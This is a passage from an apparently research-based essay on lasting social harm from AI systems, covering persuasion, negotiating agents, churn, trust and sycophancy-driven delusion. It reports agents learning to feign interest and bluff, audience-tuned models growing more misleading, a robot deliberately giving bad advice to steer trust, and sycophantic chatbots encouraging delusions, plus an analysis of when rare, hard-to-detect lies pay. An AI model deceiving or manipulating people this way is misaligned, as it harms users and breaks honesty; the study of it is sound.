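| Policy opinion after one conversation | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months later | 14% of the effect |
| Decision to donate | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | About 4.5 months later | Nothing detectable |
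| Policy opinion after eight weeks of hidden persuasion | Velez and colleagues | End of the eight weeks | Unknown |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Costello and colleagues | Straight after the correction | Nothing, but later effects unknown |
| Choice of a harmful option | Sabour and colleagues | End of the session | Unknown |

When one conversation changes someone's opinion about policy, the change seems reversible, and most of it fades without anyone correcting it. Some of it lasts, though: at the ten-month follow-up, the shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effects of human persuaders were no longer detectable by then.

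A chatbot that someone uses every day can persuade them repeatedly, renewing an effect before it fades. None of these studies measured what remains after months of effective persuasion. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after their experiment, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. Sabour and colleagues explained the best choices to their participants at the end, as they should have, so they could not observe what would have happened without that explanation.

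A belief can also fade after it has led to an irreversible action. The donors in the Save the Children test were no more generous than others a few months later, but they had already given their money, in that case to a good cause. The Claude users who ended relationships because of a false belief may later stop believing it and still not get those relationships back.

### Learning to bargain

A negotiating agent is rewarded for the value of its deal, so it has a reason to hide what it wants. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook (2017) trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner. Neither side knew what the items were worth to the other, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The researchers then let one network practise against a fixed copy of the imitator,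 and had it simulate how the conversation might continue before choosing each message.

The resulting agent learned to feign interest in items it did not value, a tactic nobody had programmed. In one negotiation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It began by asking for everything except the ball. When its human partner refused, it gave up the books, kept the hats and scored the maximum of 10 points, while the partner scored 6.

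Against the imitator, the agent averaged 8.3 points to its opponent's 4.2. People were harder to exploit. About 43% of the agent's negotiations with them ended without a deal, compared with 24% of the imitator's, because people often preferred getting nothing to giving in. With failures counted as zero, the agent averaged 4.6 points against people, slightly less than the imitator's 4.7. The agent's human partners averaged 4.2 points, while the imitator's averaged 5.8. The extra training therefore lowered people's average score by 1.6 points out of 10 without raising the agent's. As Lewis and colleagues point out, the simulated partner did not reproduce people's readiness to walk away, so the agent could not learn to expect it by practising against that partner.

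That result is nearly a decade old and comes from tiny networks, but deception has also appeared in newer models. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximise its own gain in bargaining where one side knows more than the other. The model became more deceptive, even though the training didn't reward deception and kept the model close to its original behaviour. When two copies learned by bargaining with each other, they settled into a one-sided pattern that reduced the total value of their deals.

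Models can also bluff without such training. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented better offers from elsewhere. In the auctions in *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents deceived by default, and explicit permission to deceive made them fabricate more without winning more bids. Moderate deception worked better, so an agent that learned from its results would have reason to lie sparingly, which would also make its lies harder to catch.

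### Sellers and candidates tuned to an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for an audience has the same effect. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for every product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then trained on the majority's choice. In one form of training, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model checked the output for false or misleading content.

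The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the original model.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Misleading output before | Misleading output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
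| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Misleading output increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to remain truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% for Qwen's disinformation on social media, but more than 95% of that model's posts still passed the check. Their headline figures for elections also combine one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation.

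Misleading claims and persuasive success did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, while Llama's social media posts won more readers and became more accurate. Llama's persuasive skill carried over to real people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. That test does not show whether the false claims helped.

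Agents have also begun to bargain on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold goods for the company's employees in an office marketplace. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 people took part, and the deals were worth just over $4,000 in total. Sellers with the stronger model, Opus, earned an average of $2.68 more per item than those with the weaker Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average deal price of about $22. Even so, the people with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

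The person on the other side of a negotiation may know even less. In the bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players could take advice from an AI or let it act for them, and the researchers hid from the other players whether someone had used the AI.

### One deal or many

Deception benefits an agent in a one-time deal because it has no later deals with the other side to lose. If an honest deal earns the agent 6 points and a deceptive one earns 8, it gains 2 points by lying.

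Now suppose they meet repeatedly and the partner breaks off all dealings after discovering a lie. Let h be the gain from an honest deal, d the gain from a deceptive one, q the chance that any given lie comes out, and γ the discount factor from one deal to the next. The total values are

Honest: h / (1 − γ)

Deceptive: d / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

With γ at 0.9, honesty is worth 60 points. Lying is worth 8 points if the partner always finds out, and about 29 if one lie in five is discovered. But if one lie in fifty is discovered, lying is worth about 68 points, which is again more than honesty. In this example, the two break even at a discovery rate of about 3.7% per deal.

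Repeated dealing therefore protects people only from lies they are likely to discover. A buyer may discover a false claim about a watch case when the parcel arrives, but someone negotiating over a book will probably never discover that the agent feigned interest in it, because they cannot see what the book was worth to the agent. The protection also fails if the agent learns from each deal separately, because γ is then effectively zero in its training, however often customers return.

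Research on repeated dealings between AI agents shows how severe the penalty for a discovered lie can be. *When Agents Lie* (2026), which studies broken promises in repeated games, cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after a single bad experience. A partner like that would punish an honest mistake as harshly as a lie.

Partners can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the repeated negotiations of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), AI agents said they gave the most weight to consistency and willingness to compromise when judging whether to trust one another. An agent that demands books it does not want and then gives them up appears to be compromising, so feigning interest could earn it trust as well as a better deal.

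## When people stop trusting the system

In the bargaining example, a partner who discovered a lie ended all dealings. This is the social fatal state that most resembles a physical crash. Once a person stops trusting a system and leaves, they send no more data, so the agent can't learn what would have suited them. It also can't reach someone who has deleted the app to offer them anything better, so the return criterion of Moldovan and Abbeel applies almost unchanged. The reward for that user drops to zero and stays there, but this affects the agent's choices only if it counts future rewards.

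Leaving isn't always bad for the person. Someone who permanently stops using the health app after a false reassurance and goes to a doctor instead is better off.

### Bandits whose users can leave

Ordinary bandit models assume that there will always be another trial. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) drops this assumption. In its model, a platform decides how hard to push each user, for instance how many newsletters to send. Pushing harder earns more, but each user has a limit, and a user pushed past it unsubscribes permanently. The platform knows how limits vary across the population but doesn't know any one person's.

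Johari and Schmit prove that the platform should pick one level and keep to it, rather than start low and send a little more each week. Suppose it starts with two newsletters a week and later sends three. The increase makes sense only if three is the best number for people who tolerate at least two. People who don't tolerate two will leave whether it starts with two or three, so the platform might as well send three from the start. Probing one person's limit has no value here, because the platform finds the limit only by losing the person.

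The best level x maximises r(x)(1 − F(x)), where r(x) is the reward per step and F(x) is the share of users whose limit is below x. If r(x) = x and limits range evenly from 0 to 1, the best level is 0.5, and the optimal policy loses half of all users at the first step. A level of 0.1 would lose only a tenth of users, but its average reward per step for each original user would be 0.09 instead of 0.25. Valuing the future more does not change the best level if each person's limit is fixed. It lowers the best level if limits vary independently from one step to the next, because every newsletter then risks losing more users. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best level in that case is about 0.24.

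A real platform must also learn how limits vary, which takes data from many users. In a simulation with 2,000 users, the most successful method began by finding the exact limits of 110 people. It was given the reward for each level in advance. On a real platform, finding those limits would mean pushing 110 people until they left.

Exploring one person's limit becomes worthwhile if people give a warning before they leave. In another version of the model, a user may stay after the platform pushes them too far, and the platform can tell that they were annoyed. The best policy then narrows down each person's limit but stops before finding it exactly. As the estimate improves, refining it further gains less, while another mistake could still lose all the future reward from that person. In one example, the policy never gets close to the limit of a user who would accept 0.9. The policy also starts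 higher than it would without warnings if annoyed users are likely to stay, and lower if they are likely to leave and the future counts for enough.

Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, consider a site that recommends articles by topic. A user who doesn't click may leave. If all users are alike, the best topic is the one with the highest value of

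P / (Λ(1 − P)),

where P is the chance of a click and Λ is the chance that a user who doesn't click leaves. This is the expected number of clicks before the user departs. A topic with a 50% click rate that drives away half of those who don't click earns 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2 clicks per user. A topic with a 40% click rate that drives away a tenth of them earns 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.6), or nearly 7. An A/B test that compared click rates would choose the wrong topic.

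When users differ, each click also helps the system infer what kind of user it is serving, so the best policy may show one topic for a while and then switch. In *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) assume that users leave at the first item they dislike. They prove that, for a broad class of such problems, the best policy stops exploring each user after a finite number of recommendations.

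The best policy can also drive away many users by design. In one of Keinan and Ben-Porat's examples, half the users like category A 95% of the time and the other half like it 10% of the time, while the two groups like category B 79% and 81% of the time. Always recommending B gets an average of 4.01 likes per user. The best policy always recommends A and gets 9.55, nearly all from the first group. The second group's average falls from about 4.3 likes to 0.1, and nine in ten of its members leave after one item. This is still the best outcome by Keinan and Ben-Porat's measure of "social welfare", which is the average number of likes.

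These models treat departure as permanent. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) instead allows for people to return. If people often return, departure is not a fatal state, but a company would have to measure how many do.

### An average that rises as people leave

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Eighty of them give a thumbs-up to 70% of replies and twenty to only 20%, so the average is

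(80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.2) / 100 = 60%.

If the twenty leave, the average rises to 70%, although nobody is better served. The same thing happens in the two-category example, where switching from B to A raises the share of recommendations that users like from 80% to 91%.

Counting thumbs-ups instead of averaging them reveals the loss only if nobody replaces the people who left. With one reply each, the count falls from 60 to 56. But if 20 new people join with the same mix of tastes as the original users, the chatbot has 100 users again and receives 68 thumbs-ups. Both the total and the average are now higher than at the start. To detect the problem, the company would have to keep tracking all 100 original users, including those who left.

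Departures also change what the agent learns next. Another style of reply might please the eighty 68% of the time and the twenty 60% of the time. While everyone is present, this style averages 66.4% and beats the current one. Once the twenty, who would have benefited most, have stopped rating replies, it scores 68% against the current style's 70%, and the agent rejects it.

Some platforms train their systems to keep users coming back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) combines several signals of user retention because no single one fully captures a user's long-term value. A reward built this way penalises the system when users leave. But the flattering version of ChatGPT also did better on return visits, and people who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot come back too.

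### How far trust recovers after an error

Trust usually falls before anyone leaves, and laboratory studies can measure the fall. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot arm. Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after a first puzzle without errors, and 5.69 after the robot's first failure. Two more failures made little further difference, and trust did not return to its starting level even though the robot completed a puzzle correctly between failures. However, after the first puzzle the researchers measured trust only after failures, so they could not tell how much trust the error-free puzzles restored.

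When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem than if it carried on regardless. Saying vaguely that something might have gone wrong worked about as well as explaining the error and fixing it. Acknowledging the problem made no difference after the robot had frozen for 15 seconds.

Apologies and promises are less able to restore trust when a robot keeps failing. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had offered no response. Esterwood and Robert found that no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three failures, according to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that a robot that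 keeps failing may leave no time for recovery. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), apologies improved people's opinion of how the robot communicated more than their belief in its competence.

How much people trust a chatbot after it makes a mistake depends on who corrects it. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to talk with a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. When the chatbot later corrected itself, people rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7. The rating was 4.79 when an "expert" chatbot made the correction and 4.76 when a web page did. All three methods reduced the false belief equally well. Sen and Lee conclude that the chatbot lost no credibility by correcting itself, but they measured trust only at the end, so it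 may have lost some, though less than when another source corrected it.

Better performance seems to restore more trust than words do. Sen and Lee cite research in which robots that showed real improvement ended up more trusted than they were at first. An apology alone is weak evidence of improvement, at least from a language model. In the cooperation games of *From Apology to Action* (2026), some models cooperated after apologising, but others went on as before.

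### Rewarding trust

If losing trust does so much harm, a designer might add trust to the reward. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) shows when this helps. In its simulation, a robot and a person search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear, and the reward depends on injuries and lost time. Correct advice raises trust, but wrong advice lowers it by about twice as much. For example, from a neutral level of 0.5, correct advice at one site might raise trust to 0.52, while wrong advice would lower it to 0.45.

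The robot's best policy depends on what it assumes about distrustful people. If it assumes that they ignore its advice and use their own judgement, it has no reason to manipulate them. If it assumes that they do the opposite of what it recommends, it can steer them by giving the wrong advice, so complete distrust is as useful to it as complete trust, and quicker to reach. When trust is neutral, the robot deliberately gives bad advice to make the person trust it less.

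To correct this, Guo and colleagues added a term to the reward at each site k:

new reward(k) = mission reward(k) + λ(k) × A(k).

A(k) is 1 if the robot's advice proves right and 0 otherwise. The weight λ(k) starts at about 30 and falls to nearly zero by the last site. The robot now advised honestly when several sites were left to search, even if trust was slightly below neutral, but it still gave manipulative advice at the last site.

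The extra term hurt the mission more when initial trust in the robot was low. When trust began at 0.67, the term hardly affected the mission. When trust began at 0.33, with an accurate robot and a person who actually did the opposite, the term lowered the mission score from −768 to −833 and raised final trust only from 0.22 to 0.35.

The added term rewards correct advice, the only thing that raises trust in this simulation, but real people's trust also has other sources. Sen and Lee cite an experiment in which agents that corrected their own mistakes seemed more capable than agents that made none. An agent rewarded for trust ratings could therefore gain by making small mistakes in order to correct them.

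An agent may also not need people's trust to earn a high reward. *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) simulates an organisation that distributes equipment such as solar panels among 15 households over 25 rounds. Each household accepts an offer with a probability equal to its trust, which then rises or falls depending on what it has received and how evenly the organisation has treated its neighbours. A setting c determines how much the organisation's reward depends on saving resources. When c is 1, giving nobody anything earns the maximum reward. At high values of c, the organisation learned to offer almost nothing and earned a high reward while trust collapsed.

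Telling the agent how much each household initially trusted the organisation did not reliably help the households. When saving and serving counted equally and trust was low, this information raised the organisation's reward without improving fairness or trust. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the agent used it to pass over distrustful households. An agent that had to estimate trust from acceptances and refusals shared the equipment more evenly and usually kept more trust, but received less reward. A penalty for serving fewer than half the households also improved fairness and trust in some cases. The researchers wrote the rule for trust themselves and ran each setting only five times, so the results show what could happen in such a community, but not how likely it is.

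### Trust that nobody withdraws

Trust is justified when people rely on a system about as much as its accuracy warrants. They may lose trust in a system that deserves it or keep trusting one that doesn't. A company can count the people who leave, but people who trust the system too much don't want to leave, and their usage looks the same as that of people whose trust is justified.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an assistant is unreliable. Students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table gives the share of students who switched to the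 assistant's answer.

| Student's view of the fifth question | Learned the right answer after each conversation? | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers became more sceptical of an assistant that kept getting them wrong, although most of those who were unsure still gave in to it. Among students who did not learn the answers, the assistant's record made no significant difference. Trust tended to start high and fell only when students saw evidence of errors. Even then, students could not tell whether the assistant was mistaken or trying to mislead them. Of the tactics examined, flattery was most strongly associated with successful persuasion.

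People who ask the health app about a symptom are like the students who never learned the answers, at least until the symptom gets worse. Jones and colleagues also asked how likely students were to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation. Among the unsure students who had no feedback, the assistant that had been wrong four times scored 3.9 out of 7 and the one that had been right scored 4.5. The difference was not statistically significant.

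## Harm that remains after the exploration stops

Rolling back a chatbot, as OpenAI did in April 2025, does not undo its effects on users. Most of the shift in opinion after one political conversation fades within months without help, while a death is permanent. Dependence, loneliness and delusion lie between these extremes, and for them, how long recovery takes matters as well as whether it happens. Moldovan and Abbeel's return criterion requires only that the agent eventually get home, however long that takes. A user who needs ten years to stop depending on a chatbot would satisfy it as fully as one who needs a week.

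### Two weeks without an AI assistant

Researchers can test whether loneliness is reversible by taking the assistant away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and anyone who kept to the full fourteen days earned $80. Few of them used ChatGPT mainly for company, and 84.4% said they used it most often for productivity.

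Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, enough to move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The fourteen-day group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Time spent working, mood and general well-being did not change detectably. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking an assistant. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges like these, although their analysis of this is exploratory.

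Participants were randomly assigned, so the result can be read as causal, with some reservations. They knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. The fourteen-day group was also more likely to finish the final survey (86% against 74%), though an analysis that adjusted for dropouts gave similar results.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Only 442 people answered the follow-up survey, in which the fourteen-day group reported still using AI less than the others. But usage records from 326 participants showed no significant difference in AI use. The benefit may have lasted because people had renewed their social habits, or because they had not fully resumed their old use of AI.

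So established users can become less lonely within two weeks, and loneliness fell more for those who had held their accounts longest. This is encouraging, since the effects of long use might have been harder to reverse. The experiment does not show that ChatGPT had made these people lonely, because switching a system off may not have the opposite effect of switching it on, as the experiment on X's feed showed.

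The study also provides little evidence about severe dependence. People could join only if they were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who felt unable to. At the follow-up, the two groups did not differ significantly in problematic use, meaning use that is compulsive or gets in the way of daily life. The researchers also paid people to stay away from AI, whereas an agent rewarded for return visits would have no reason to suggest staying away.

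In an earlier study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely but also socialised less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the season.

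People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and someone having a lonely month may well talk to a chatbot more. The comparisons between text and voice are closer to causal because participants were assigned to one or the other. For the same amount of use, those assigned to voice were less dependent than those assigned to text. But voice also led people to talk for longer, so adjusting for time removes part of its effect.

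Participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and their dependence after the first week averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who were more dependent at that point tended to still be more dependent at the end of the study. This suggests that dependence persists to some extent, but these people were still using the chatbot every day.

### Flattery and quarrels

Sycophancy can also affect a user's relationships with other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship,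 for instance by apologising. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The effect on these intentions is causal, but the researchers measured them immediately after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised. A person's certainty of being right may pass in a few days, but whether the quarrel can still be mended by then depends on the other person, whom the chatbot cannot observe.

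*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, who either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They did not spend less time with other people, but by the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

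In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This seems to conflict with what Cheng and colleagues found, but the comparisons differ. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that took no side. In their other experiment, which used invented conflicts, Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic reply with one that agreed with most people that the user was in the wrong. Some of the difference they found there may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. The two teams also asked different questions, and a person can see the other side of a quarrel and still not want to apologise.

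### How agreement turns into delusion

Some users leave long chatbot conversations dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs. Researchers call this *delusional spiralling*, and the press often calls it "AI psychosis", although many cases may not meet the clinical definition of psychosis. Chandra and colleagues cite the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

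Their mathematical model, used earlier to show how small influences add up, also explains how agreement strengthens a belief. In each round, the more confident the user is in a claim, the more likely they are to say it. The chatbot then looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, and mentions one. In an impartial reply, it picks the fact at random, while in a sycophantic reply, it backs whatever the user just said.

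The user takes every reply to be impartial, so a reply that supports the falsehood makes them more likely to express it next time, which can bring another supporting reply. This can happen even if the chatbot isn't trying to convince the user of anything in particular.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They cite a study that measured rates of 50% to 70% in leading models. To separate the effect of flattery from that of error, they also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero, so flattery does more harm than false claims alone.

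In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced spiralling, but sycophancy still raised the rate significantly, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. This is because a truthful chatbot can still choose which fact to mention. The chance that at least one of its two facts supports the falsehood is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

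| Chatbot | Chance of supporting the falsehood when the user voices it | Chance of supporting the falsehood when the user voices the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Always sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 16% |
| Always sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 0% |

Let p be the user's confidence in the falsehood. With the truthful sycophant, the average push towards the falsehood in each round, counted in facts, is

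0.28p − 0.68(1 − p).

Here 0.28 is 0.64 − 0.36, and 0.68 is 0.84 − 0.16. The result is negative when p is below about 71%, so the conversation tends to lead the user back to the truth. Above 71%, it tends to lead them further into the falsehood. If the sycophant can invent evidence, the threshold is 50%. Limiting it to true facts therefore gives an undecided user some protection, but three misleading facts in a row are enough to take them past 71%.

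Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. Spirals became much rarer but were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. With a chatbot that invented evidence, the risk was highest at moderate rates of sycophancy, because users noticed very frequent flattery. A chatbot that selected true facts misled these wary users more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral.

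The model also gives an idea of how long a correction might take. Twelve one-sided replies take an undecided user past 99% confidence in the falsehood. If the developer then switches to an impartial chatbot, whose replies support the truth 60% of the time and the falsehood 40%, the truth makes a net gain of one fact in every five replies. The user therefore needs 60 replies on average just to become undecided again.

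This simulated user always recovers in the end, because they give every new fact its proper weight. Psychiatrists define a delusion partly by the fact that contrary evidence does not change it. The model is therefore better at explaining how someone could form a false belief than how a person with a clinical delusion might recover from it. As a simulation, it also cannot show that sycophancy caused any actual case.

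### Chat logs, patients and deaths

Evidence from actual cases is more detailed but cannot separate cause from effect. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who had been psychologically harmed by using chatbots, according to them or their families. A language model labelled the 391,562 messages, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

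Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers excluded chat histories that showed no delusions and had no comparison group of ordinary users. The figures describe what these conversations contained. A high rate of flattery would fit either a chatbot that creates delusions or one that goes along with existing delusions.

Hospital records raise the same difficulty. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports a study at a large medical centre where 61% of such cases were first episodes of psychosis. Chatbots may have helped bring on some of these episodes, but people in the early stages of an undiagnosed illness may also be especially drawn to a listener who agrees with them.

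Chandra and colleagues cite press reports that link delusional spirals to at least 14 deaths. The harm is permanent, but the chatbot's role in it is alleged, and some of the families are pursuing that allegation in court. The agent must cause a social fatal state, so a death after a conversation does not meet the definition until someone has established that the chatbot caused it.

### How many people show signs of distress

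The companies have published some rates, but measured them differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives shares of weekly users and of messages, while the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues gives shares of conversations in one week of December 2025.

| Sign | Company | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
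| Possible psychosis or mania | OpenAI | 0.07% | 0.01% | – |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | OpenAI | 0.15% | 0.05%, including indirect signs of suicidal thoughts | – |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | OpenAI | 0.15% | 0.03% | – |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | Anthropic | – | – | About 0.3% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality | Anthropic | – | – | 0.048% |

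The technology newsletter Platformer calculated how many people OpenAI's percentages represent. With more than 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates.

These figures estimate how common the signs are, not how much harm chatbots cause. Someone planning suicide may have been doing so before opening the app. OpenAI's three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once, and the company warns that a detector for such rare events will also flag some people who are well. Anthropic's 0.048% may be too low because many people who act on a false belief never mention it to the chatbot.

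Weekly figures also don't measure how long the problem lasts for each person. The same 1.2 million people could be heavily attached to ChatGPT all year, or the attachment could be brief and affect different people each week, up to 52 times as many over a year. OpenAI would have to follow individuals over time to find out which.

The company reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in these sensitive areas by 65% to 80%. That figure measures the chatbot's behaviour after the update and does not show whether the people who received the earlier replies got better.

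### When withdrawal causes the harm

Changing or removing a chatbot can itself harm people who have become attached to it, whereas a turbine's backup policy reduces the fuel without damaging the machine.

The Replika app offers an AI companion, which many users treat as a friend or romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic role play for users everywhere. Companions that had gone along with flirting now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

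De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared posts in the user community before and after the removal, and found mourning and worse mental health afterwards (*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). Given the timing, the update probably caused the distress, but people who post about an update may be more upset than those who don't. Members of these forums can also be unusually attached. In a survey of 101 of them, users said they felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend.

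According to *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023), Replika users called what followed an update "post-update blues". They reported that a companion could behave strangely for a few hours to a couple of months. Some users restored its old manner by rating its replies, but the next major update reset it. These reports describe how long the software took to recover, and the users' grief may have been shorter or longer.

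Something similar happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that protests led the company to restore GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found expressions of grief and betrayal, and *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) compares the grief in one online community to bereavement. One member of that community felt that ChatGPT was still not the same after GPT-4o came back. These comments show that some people grieved, but not how many or for how long.

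*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 changes or closures on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. It tracked the language in each platform's Reddit forums and used unrelated forums to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after a disruption. Several of these rose more when the change removed features that had sustained the relationship, or when the company gave users little help with the transition.

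The average probably overstates the effect of an ordinary update, because Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off users' access altogether or drew a documented negative reaction. The data also describe whole forums, so part of the rise could come from distressed people posting more often rather than individuals feeling worse.

Losing a chatbot made these people more distressed but made the participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment less lonely, perhaps because the circumstances were so different. The participants had volunteered, knew they would get their assistants back and mostly used them for practical tasks. Replika's users lost something they regarded as a partner, without warning or any say. A developer who withdraws a chatbot because it has made some people dependent may help most of its users while putting the dependent ones at risk. Some of that risk may come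 from withdrawing it suddenly. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who were warned that an AI interaction would end felt less loss than people whose interaction ended abruptly, and the difference was greatest among the most attached.

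## How to tell that a social limit has been crossed

Before deciding whether to withdraw a chatbot, a developer has to find out whether it has done lasting harm. A social fatal state involves a harmful condition, an agent that caused it and no reliable way to reverse it, and no single test checks for all three. The developer can examine the system itself, compare its users with people it did not affect, ask users for their own judgement, or stop the system and see whether users recover.

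### Manipulation and its four parts

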